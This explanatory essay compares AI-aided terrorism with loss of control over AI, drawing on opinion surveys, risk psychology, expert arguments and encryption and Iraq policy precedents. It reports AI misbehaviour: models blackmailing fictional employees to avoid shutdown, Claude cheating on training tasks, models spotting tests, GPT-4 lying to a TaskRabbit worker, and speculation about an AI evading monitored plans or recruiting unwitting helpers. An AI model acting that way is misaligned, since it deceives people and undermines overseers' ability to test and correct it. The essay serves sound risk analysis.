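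Defenders learn from the attacks in "Decentralised mayhem". NATO sets up a 24-hour centre to coordinate cyber defence, the EU creates a cyber police force, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of very large models. Companies sell AI systems to protect customers from the hackers, and by 2029 an uneasy balance has returned. Such a recovery is more plausible after a wave of hacking than after an attack with a contagious disease, which could be catastrophic the first time it succeeded.

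Attackers can learn as well. Carpenter and colleagues model attacks as independent of one another, but they accept that several may follow in quick succession once somebody finds a method that works. Terrorists could also take ideas from published scenarios. A misaligned AI system could do the same, or it might use the scenarios to avoid every plan people were watching for and choose one that nobody had imagined. The researchers therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for specialists to share and compare them.

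## How do the public and experts rank terrorist misuse against loss of control?

In most recent surveys, both the American public and experts worry more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping human control. The order tends to reverse when surveys ask about human extinction. Hardly any pollsters ask about terrorists separately from hostile governments, criminals and companies, so the surveys measure fear of misuse in general better than fear of terrorism.

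### What the public fears

The most direct comparison is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of American adults chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Most of the rest had no opinion. Misuse led even though recent news of warnings about rogue AI agents had presumably made people more likely to choose the agents.

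People who chose misuse may also have worried about AI itself. In the same poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

CBS News and YouGov had found the same order two weeks earlier without making people choose. They interviewed 2,051 American adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Since the two polls used different questions, the order is less likely to depend on one pollster's wording.

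Neither pollster mentioned terrorists or weapons, and "humans" could include governments, fraudsters and the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in those companies' leaders, so some of the 52% may have been thinking of executives rather than terrorists.

Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Between April and August 2025, the polling company Civiqs asked Americans who considered AI unsafe to explain why in their own words. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) lists malicious use by "bad actors" among the main reasons, along with inaccurate information and too little control and regulation.

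In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). We can't compare this figure with Gallup's 87%, because people can think an attack is likely without considering it the most important problem, and they can want the government to prevent something they think is unlikely.

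Some poll questions don't separate misuse from loss of control. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A respondent worried about hacking might have pictured a criminal using a chatbot, or an AI system acting alone, like the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in July.

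Americans also fear terrorism apart from AI. Of the 1,001 registered voters Fox News (2026) polled in March 2026, 73% were extremely or very concerned about attacks by Islamic terrorists, 70% about attacks by other terrorists, 66% about AI and 86% about inflation. Fox News asked about terrorists and AI separately, so the poll can't show how many people connect them.

### AI as a protection against epidemics

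The public seems to have heard little of the fear that AI company leaders described privately to Axios. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). When asked how AI would affect various areas of life over the next five years, people expected it to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention, and those with high incomes were even more hopeful.

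These ratings don't show that the public considered AI-aided plagues and dismissed them. The "biosecurity and pandemics" category combined protection against deliberate attacks with preparation for the next natural disease, and five years after COVID-19 began, many people probably thought of faster vaccines. The public also rated the category as a smaller problem today than anything else on the list except AI, so most people probably had no settled opinion.

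The hopeful view is also compatible with the experts' fear, because AI could help scientists contain several natural outbreaks and still help one person start a much worse one.

Seismic later tested which warnings might persuade people to act, for example by signing a petition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) describes an online experiment with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages on six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk did worst.

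This measures how persuasive a message is, not how likely people think the danger is. A parent might sign a petition about chatbots for children while believing that a plague would be far worse. Still, the result suggests that campaigners could rouse the public more easily by warning about AI-aided weapons than about extinction, and more easily still by warning about jobs.

### What experts fear

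Saeri and colleagues questioned their 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. This procedure, called a *Delphi study*, is meant to remove disagreements caused only by misunderstanding and to stop famous participants from swaying the rest.

The experts estimated a 21.0% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions, and about a 17% chance that misalignment would. With practical precautions, the estimates fell to 12% and 9%. Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. More experts chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) than any other risk. Random choices from the 24 risks would have given each risk 12.5%. Misalignment was not among the five risks chosen most often.

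The gap between 21% and 17% is too small to support a firm ranking. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. The two figures also come from different groups, because experts estimated probabilities only for risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts who specialize in a risk may well be more worried about it than others are.

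Terrorists account for an unknown part of the 21%, because the category also covers governments and cybercriminals and includes purely financial catastrophes. The experts may also have been pessimistic in general. They gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with practical precautions, the same chance they gave weapons and cyberattacks.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited almost 100,000 people who had published papers on AI to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Instead of asking for probabilities, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, compared with 4.0% for alignment and control and 3.4% for existential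 risk.

The lead depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put worries about advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. Adding these to alignment and existential risk gives up to 10.4% for loss of control, or less if some answers counted in more than one category. The researchers also had a separate category for "misuse" (9.9%), illustrated by a worry about AI "in the wrong hands". Adding that to malicious use gives up to 20.5%. On a generous count of both, misuse still leads, but by roughly two to one rather than three to one.

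Few of these researchers seem to have been thinking of terrorists. O'Donovan and colleagues define malicious use as deliberate harm by members of the public or criminals, but the answer they quote as an example is about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations".

People who work in national security put misuse further ahead of loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 American practitioners and experts, conducted between April and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. Of the respondents, 72% placed "adversarial misuse" among the top three threats to national security, and 70% thought AI already raised the risk of biological weapons or would do so within three years. They disagreed about whether small groups or governments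 were the main biological threat.

A third of these former officials and military officers also expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way for people to regain it. This suggests that many people who put misuse first also take loss of control seriously.

### Two older surveys

In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern several scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The scenario closest to the fear of terrorists was that AI would let "dangerous groups" make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 73% said this deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) worried more of them. A scenario in which a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals causes a catastrophe did not make the top five.

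O'Donovan and colleagues criticise this survey because an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and because asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they could predict the future. The second objection is reasonable for the survey's forecasts, but it matters less for the question about dangerous groups, which asked researchers how concerned they were, not how likely an outcome was.

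The order was different in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where both experts and superforecasters ranked AI above engineered pathogens as a potential cause of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100, argued in teams and then revised their estimates. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the median biosecurity expert put the chance from engineered pathogens at 1%. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% for AI and 0.01% for engineered pathogens.

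This is only a rough comparison of loss of control with terrorism, because an engineered pathogen could also come from a government or a laboratory accident, and an AI system might use one itself, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*.

### Why the rankings differ

The surveys cover different periods and different amounts of harm, as the table shows.

| Survey | Who answered | Period | Harm in question | Ranked higher |
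|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | American adults | None given | "Harm to humanity" | Misuse |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | AI experts | Five years | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similar | Misuse, narrowly |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | AI researchers | None given | Any | Misuse |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | 30 years | Any that deserves concern | Misuse |
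| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | To 2100 | Extinction | AI, above engineered pathogens |

The threshold of harm probably matters most. The tournament's participants also estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave 2.13% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens, which made AI nearly three times as likely to cause a disaster of that size, compared with 38 times as likely to cause extinction. The wider gap for extinction makes sense, because an epidemic tends to leave survivors in remote places or with natural immunity, whereas a hostile AI system could keep looking for them. The Delphi study's threshold was far lower, and a single bad epidemic or cyberattack could reach it.

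The period matters because terrorists can already use AI, while an irreversible loss of control would presumably take more capable systems than today's. Someone could consistently think that misuse is the greater danger until 2030 and that loss of control is the greater danger this century. By the end of the century, the most capable AI systems may have changed far more than the people who want to commit mass murder.

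The wording of a survey question can greatly change the answer. When Grace and colleagues described dangerous groups with engineered viruses, 73% of AI researchers thought the scenario deserved serious concern. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name a single worry without suggesting any, only 10.6% mentioned malicious use of any kind. Both results can be right because most people will agree that a plague is worrying when asked, but someone who can name only one worry may think first of fake news or their own job.

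The ranking also depends on who answers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 5% of the researchers who considered human-level AI inevitable named alignment or existential risk as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not consider it inevitable. Loss of control would therefore rank higher in a survey that attracted more of the first group. Only about 5% of the people they invited completed the survey, so nobody knows how well the respondents represent the field. In the tournament, AI experts thought extinction through AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a proven record, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

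The rankings suggest that people who fear misuse most are usually thinking about the next few years, while forecasters who put AI itself first are often thinking about human extinction. The rankings therefore don't show which danger is greater.

### What makes terrorism frightening

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began studying why people fear some dangers far more than others that kill more people. They asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that most of these qualities fell into two groups. *Dread risk* covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal, and that people do not choose to face. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

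Ordinary people's judgements of a hazard closely followed its dread score. The higher the score, the riskier they considered the hazard and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths per year. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first.

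An engineered disease would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. People could not see it coming or choose to avoid it, doctors might not recognise it, and it could kill millions. Driving would score lower on both because drivers have some control and years of experience, even though road accidents kill more than a million people a year.

Slovic also observed that an accident can cause alarm out of proportion to its death toll if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The 2001 anthrax letters fit this description. They killed five people but raised the possibility of a similar attack on a much larger scale.

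Dread can itself lead to deaths. After September 11, many Americans drove long distances instead of flying. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths in the following year, roughly half the number killed in the attacks.

But Slovic thought ordinary people cared about things that a death count leaves out, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe and whether those who bear the risk also get the benefits. He therefore did not conclude that the public was simply wrong and the experts right. His point applies strongly to engineered epidemics, because the number of people who died of bioterrorism last year is a poor guide to the risk of a rare event that might kill millions.

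Dread explains why people fear terrorists with advanced technology, but not why they fear misuse more than loss of control, because an AI system that nobody could stop would also be new and could kill everyone.

Familiarity is a better explanation. People think a danger is more likely when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Most adults can remember a terrorist attack, and many have received a fraudulent message, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle to relate such a danger to their own lives, and that films like *The Terminator* make it feel like fantasy.

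They also argue that people avoid warnings about extinction because they dislike reminders of their own death. That can't be the whole explanation, since messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and those messages did better in their own test. The lack of familiar examples fits the results better. As Trippenbach and colleagues point out, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion, and its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Many of the older viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

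If familiarity has this much influence, the public's ranking could change quickly. A few well-publicised cases of AI systems escaping their restrictions might push loss of control ahead, while one AI-assisted epidemic would put terrorist misuse further ahead.

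## Is terrorist misuse or loss of control the greater danger?

Terrorist misuse is probably more likely than loss of control over the next few years, because it takes less capable AI and some people already want to kill on a large scale. Loss of control could do more damage, because people might never regain control. The surveys disagree partly because ranking the two dangers depends on how much weight people give to a terrible outcome that may never happen.

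| | Terrorist misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intent drives the harm | A person who wants to kill | No person's; the AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend |
| How capable the AI must be | Able to supply what the attacker lacks | Able to defeat attempts to correct it or shut it down |
| How large the harm could be | Millions of deaths, perhaps far more | Up to human extinction |
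| Evidence so far | Conventional attacks planned with AI, but no weapon of mass destruction | Misbehaviour in tests and a few real incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Chance to recover and learn | Good, unless the first attack is enormous | Good after small failures, none after a final one |

### Intent and capability

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment by whether a person or the AI system has the bad intent, because the two need different defences. Police can investigate a terrorist's friends, purchases and past threats, but when an AI system is misaligned there may be no guilty person to find.

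*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that methods that make AI more obedient may reduce the danger of losing control of it but increase the danger of misuse, since a terrorist needs a system that does what he wants. An AI system far more capable than people may take power for itself if it is misaligned, but if it faithfully serves its operators, any of them could use it to seize power or do terrible harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current methods involve this tradeoff, but that it can be avoided. For instance, a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, although that protects people only while the developer controls the model and deserves their trust.

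AI doesn't have to be very capable to help a terrorist. Anthropic judges that one of its 2026 models could already give meaningful help with a known weapon. To escape human control permanently, a system would have to carry out long plans, acquire money and computers, and defeat every attempt to shut it down. Nobody has shown that a current system could do all of that.

How much this difference matters depends on how fast AI improves. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away, though it might take much longer. Righetti's central estimate was a 1% chance of a deadly epidemic each year once AI substantially helps novices. If the world spent five years at that level before far more capable systems arrived, the total chance would be about 5%, and a longer wait would raise it further. Faster progress would give terrorists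 less time but bring loss of control closer.

### Scale and recovery

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential disasters from catastrophes, which affect roughly a tenth of humanity but allow an eventual recovery. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed about a third of its people. The epidemic in Righetti's central estimate would kill 2.5 million people, about 0.03% of the world's population.

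A much worse attack is conceivable. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology like Bostrom's black ball that could kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one, but Nielsen argues that very capable AI might find it centuries sooner than people would. If such a recipe exists, the worst case of misuse is nearly as bad as the worst case of loss of control. Martin sees no obvious path from gradual social breakdown to existential catastrophe except through the spread of dangerous weapons technology, although his ratings rest on intuition.

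After most terrorist attacks, survivors can work out what happened and make the next attack harder. After a small failure of control, such as the breakout at OpenAI in July 2026, a company can also study its system and change how it trains the next one.

*The Problem* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such lessons may not apply to more powerful systems. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. The essay compares testing an AI to testing a candidate for high office by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching. You would learn little about what he would do with real power. Similarly, a system that has no chance of taking over may behave well, and developers would learn how it behaves with a real chance only by giving it one.

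### The evidence so far

The interviews with former members of Boko Haram suggest that terrorists have used AI in real conflicts, whereas most evidence about misaligned AI comes from tests. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards it behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it helped the researchers understand the tasks. In another experiment, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut them down.

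Critics object that researchers set up these situations to invite bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used tasks from Anthropic's real training. His reply is convincing for the cheating experiment but less so for the blackmail experiment, which was set in a fictional company.

Tests are also becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before releasing a model. This makes both dangers harder to measure, especially loss of control. Researchers can use harmless tasks to measure how much a model helps people, but no similar trial can show what a model would do if it could take over.

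Barak finds the record more reassuring. He describes current models as having "bounded misalignment", by which he means that they misread instructions, take shortcuts or break common-sense rules to finish a task, but rarely pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. One model can therefore monitor another with little danger that the two will conspire. He adds that models already make long and complicated plans, so if ability alone led to scheming, we might expect to see more of it by now. He accepts that scheming could still emerge and that it would be hard to detect.

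Both fears go well beyond this evidence. A group that improves its bombs with a chatbot is a long way from starting an epidemic, and a model that cheats on a programming task is even further from seizing power. To seize power, a model would need abilities that current systems lack and a lasting aim that conflicts with ours.

### The case for putting misuse first

Someone can argue that misuse is the greater danger without predicting what AI systems will pursue. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill a great many people but lacked the skill to do it, and AI is getting better at supplying skill.

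Terrorist misuse could come first, and need attention sooner, without being the greater danger. Those who rank it first can reply that the order still matters, because an epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks could leave governments too weak or too suspicious of one another to deal with anything worse. This is a good reason to act on misuse early, but it doesn't show that misuse would do more harm in the end.

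### Why Yudkowsky and Soares put loss of control first

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). MIRI's essay, which Rob Bensinger mainly wrote and both men reviewed, gives a similar argument in four steps:

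1. A system that can complete long, difficult tasks has to keep pursuing a goal when something gets in its way, as a chess program keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does.
2. Developers reward a model's behaviour during training, but they can't directly choose or check the goals that result.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
4. A *superintelligence*, an AI system much better than people at every kind of thinking, would beat humanity in a conflict, as chess programs now beat every human player.

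If this is right, it makes little difference whether terrorists or someone else obtains a superintelligence. MIRI argues that nobody could command one, so it would not give its owner power as an ordinary weapon does. MIRI expects the same disaster whether a cult, a dictator or an elected government builds one, and so rejects the idea that the world would be safe if the right people built it first.

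A review of the book in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, objects that the argument depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has challenged the third of MIRI's steps, arguing that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, and that trying to seize it has drawbacks. Amodei also thinks the argument oversimplifies AI, since real models pick up a mix of humanlike traits instead of one fixed goal.

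Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply to Sharadin that a vastly superior system could seize power without giving up much. They add that more resources would always help with an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure", unlike a limited one such as "have fun tonight". They also answer the objection that AI may have no single goal, arguing that a system with a mixture of habits and aims could still make plans and so discover that power is useful. They conclude that the argument is credible but not established.

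That verdict is fair, and it doesn't support MIRI's confidence. The institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction at 90% or more if governments don't intervene aggressively. Each of the four steps is plausible, but all of them must be nearly certain to justify a forecast that high. The argument also applies only to superintelligence, and terrorists could do great harm with much weaker systems before anyone builds it.

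### Why Amodei treats the problems separately

Amodei asks his readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appears in a data centre. A national security adviser would first want to know whether the country was hostile. Even if it simply did as it was told, it would be a nation of mercenaries, and terrorists could try to hire some of them. A company that solved either problem, loss of control or misuse by terrorists, could still face the other.

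Amodei doubts that a large number of well-behaved AI systems would be enough to keep dangerous ones in check, whether those served terrorists or pursued aims of their own. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so many could fail together, and a few hostile systems could do great damage with any technology that favours the attacker.

A good objection to Amodei is that the two problems are linked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that work on one can make the other worse. Nielsen goes further and argues that many alignment researchers have made a disaster more likely, although he says he hopes he is wrong. He points out that a popular alignment method, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product. Its success drew money and talent into a race to build more powerful AI.

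A supporter of Amodei can answer that problems may need separate solutions even when those solutions are linked. Brakes make it possible to drive faster, but removing them wouldn't make cars safer. Nielsen says that control over AI may well be helpful, but that it doesn't make AI safe if the people in control want to do harm. The two men therefore agree that alignment alone won't stop terrorists, but disagree about whether AI companies should be the ones to pursue it.

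Amodei thinks we should probably worry substantially more about governments and other powerful organisations, including AI companies, using AI to seize or keep power than about terrorists misusing it.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both fears

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, with people staying in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accept that the risk of bioweapons is "real" and that terrorists will probably find some use for chatbots. But they don't consider bioterrorism an AI risk, just as they don't consider it an internet risk, because the same restrictions on materials and equipment would stop an attacker with or without AI.

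In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By *speculative* they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that in early 2025 had an estimated chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question. They also doubt that anyone would give real power to an AI system that took its instructions too literally. They argue that if a robot robbed a shop because its owner had asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible", it would be switched off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

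The comparison with the internet is sound if AI only repeats what a search engine can find. The evidence from trials with novices is mixed, since AI improved their written answers but brought no clear benefit in the laboratory. Restrictions on materials would protect people in either case, but might have to be much stricter if AI greatly increased the number of capable attackers.

Their argument about the robot has a different weakness. It assumes that bad systems fail early and visibly, but a system that can recognise a test might pass it and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on the protections that banks and power companies already have against human attackers. This reply is plausible for systems like today's but less so for a system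 much more capable than the people checking it, though they doubt that such a system will escape human control.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the slow timetable. It argues that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious. Many doctors were consulting ChatGPT while hospitals were still wary of much simpler prediction software. The companies that develop AI also use their own newest models immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would give little protection against a system that went wrong inside one of them. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, adds that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that wouldn't show that AI will resemble past technologies.

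### How the worst case decides the ranking

A common way to compare dangers is by their expected deaths. The chances and death tolls in this table are invented.

| Invented case | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided terrorist attack | 2% | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |
| Loss of control, if far less likely | 0.0001% | 8 billion | 8,000 |
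| Much worse terrorist attack | 0.01% | 4 billion | 400,000 |

In the first two rows, terrorism is 20 times as likely as loss of control, but loss of control has 400 times as many expected deaths. A terrorist attack that killed a million people would have more expected deaths only if the chance of loss of control were below one in 400,000. In the third row, that chance is one in a million, so terrorism has more. The worst case matters for terrorism too. In the last row, a very unlikely attack that killed half of humanity would add 20 times as many expected deaths as the much likelier attack that killed a million.

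Some people would give extinction even more weight than the table does, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If they treat that loss as practically infinite, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs every other danger. Narayanan and Kapoor note that calculations with infinities tend to produce absurd conclusions.

They also object to the probabilities themselves. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters have neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model for loss of control to AI, so they rely on personal judgement. Their estimates range from 90% or more among MIRI's leaders to 0.38% for the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament. No experiment can yet show whether the right figure is one in a thousand or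 one in a million, and that difference reverses the ranking in the table.

This is a serious objection to treating the result as a measurement, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger. Ignoring it amounts to treating its probability as zero, which nobody has measured either. The asteroid's risk was also speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, yet astronomers watched it closely until they knew whether it would hit Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI risks, so they differ from their critics mainly over what governments should do while those risks remain uncertain.

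Estimates of the danger from terrorism are uncertain too, but they rest on more evidence. Researchers can study past plots, count the people with relevant training and run laboratory trials. Ranking the two dangers therefore means comparing a rough estimate for terrorism with something closer to a guess for loss of control. One can reasonably rank misuse first because the evidence for it is stronger, or loss of control first because more is at stake, but no calculation can combine evidence and stakes into a reliable ranking.

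### Where the two dangers meet

The same dangerous knowledge would be useful to a terrorist and to a misaligned AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) observes that stories of extreme AI catastrophe often depend on dual-use technologies such as genetically engineered pathogens. Nielsen therefore thinks it is a mistake to argue mainly about whether machines will escape our control. He thinks the amount of destructive power AI makes available matters most, whether people or machines use it. He has met people who dismiss the whole danger because they find rogue machines implausible, although a person could use the same power.

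Nielsen is right that people who doubt machines will go rogue still have reason to fear terrorists. But the consequences also depend on whether a terrorist or an AI system has the power to do harm. Police can arrest a terrorist, who can do only one person's work, while an AI system might run as thousands of copies in several countries.

A person could also release a harmful AI system on purpose. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threatening messages on Twitter and harmed nobody. The user may have meant it as a joke. With a much more capable agent, the same misuse could lead to loss of control, because the user might be unable to stop it. Grey and Segerie mention another route, in which someone makes a system misaligned by deliberately corrupting its training.

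These cases suggest that some terrorists could want a superintelligence even if nobody could command it. A group that hopes to govern a territory may have no reason to want an AI system that won't obey, but a cult that wants the world to end has no need to stay in command.

Cooperation could also begin with the AI system. A system without a body would need people or robots to do physical work, and Amodei points out that people already do many things for others they have never met. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers had the model ask a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out machines. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had guided the model through parts of this, so it was far from acting independently.

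A more capable system might pay its helpers, deceive them or find people who shared its aims, perhaps in an existing extremist group. Most helpers would not need to know what the work was for, or that they were working for a machine. If the work led to a deadly attack, investigators might arrest all the helpers and conclude that they had broken up a terrorist cell.

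## What policies has the fear supported, and do they help against loss of control?

American officials have cited terrorists to argue for limits on encryption, the invasion of Iraq and, more recently, checks on the sale of synthetic DNA. Some of today's measures would also hinder a misaligned AI system, but none of them changes its goals.

### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had the best methods almost to themselves until 1976, when the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people who had never met to communicate securely. By the early 1990s anyone with a personal computer could use strong encryption, and the US government feared losing its ability to listen to suspects.

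The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the Clipper chip as part of a voluntary programme to make telephone calls more secure. The chip would encrypt calls, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key. Officials planned to split each key between two agencies, which would release their halves only when the police had legal authority for a wiretap (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015).

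Fear of terrorists was part of the argument for restricting encryption from early on. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) warned that the encryption protecting business secrets could also serve "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals". It gave the same reason for continuing to restrict exports of the strongest encryption products, which American law then classed as munitions.

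The chip had little support outside the government. Only two of the 320 public comments on it were favourable, and in a 1994 poll 80% of Americans opposed it. Dorothy Denning, who later told Congress that cyberterrorism was rare, was one of its few prominent defenders. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated terrorist group would choose the one code to which American officials held the keys when it could easily get others. Then Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

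That ended the chip project, but officials spent several more years promoting schemes in which private companies would hold the keys. In *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997), the head of the FBI called the spread of "virtually uncrackable encryption" one of the hardest problems facing the police. The government gave up in September 1999 and removed nearly all limits on exports of retail encryption products.

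Money may have mattered more than privacy. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor was the industry's warning that key-holding schemes would stunt American technology companies' growth abroad. A 1998 study had projected that the export limits would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, though the study came from an institute that wanted to abolish the limits. The limits also did lasting damage to security. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the deliberately weak encryption that American companies had built for export in the 1990s.

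The officials were right that terrorists would use encryption. The Islamic State later relied on encrypted messaging apps. Banks, hospitals and more than a billion ordinary people rely on them too. But Leahy's objection was sound, because the policy would have weakened everyone's protection while terrorists switched to another product. The same objection is worth raising about every measure that people now propose against terrorists with AI.

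### The war in Iraq

The other precedent, the invasion of Iraq, cost far more. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein could secretly give one of his hidden weapons to terrorists. The United States and its allies invaded two months later.

This was a reason for war only if Iraq had the weapons, Saddam was willing to hand them to people he could not control, and an invasion would make that less likely. American intelligence agencies had been confident about the weapons but not about the rest. In October 2002 they judged that Saddam was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving it a reason to invade, and that he might be more willing to launch them if he became desperate. On that view, an invasion could cause the handover it was meant to prevent.

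The claim about the weapons was false. American inspectors concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active programme to replace it. Troops found several thousand chemical munitions, but these were mostly corroded and dated from before 1991. The war killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. It also created the conditions in which Al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later became the Islamic State, grew and tried out chemical weapons of its own.

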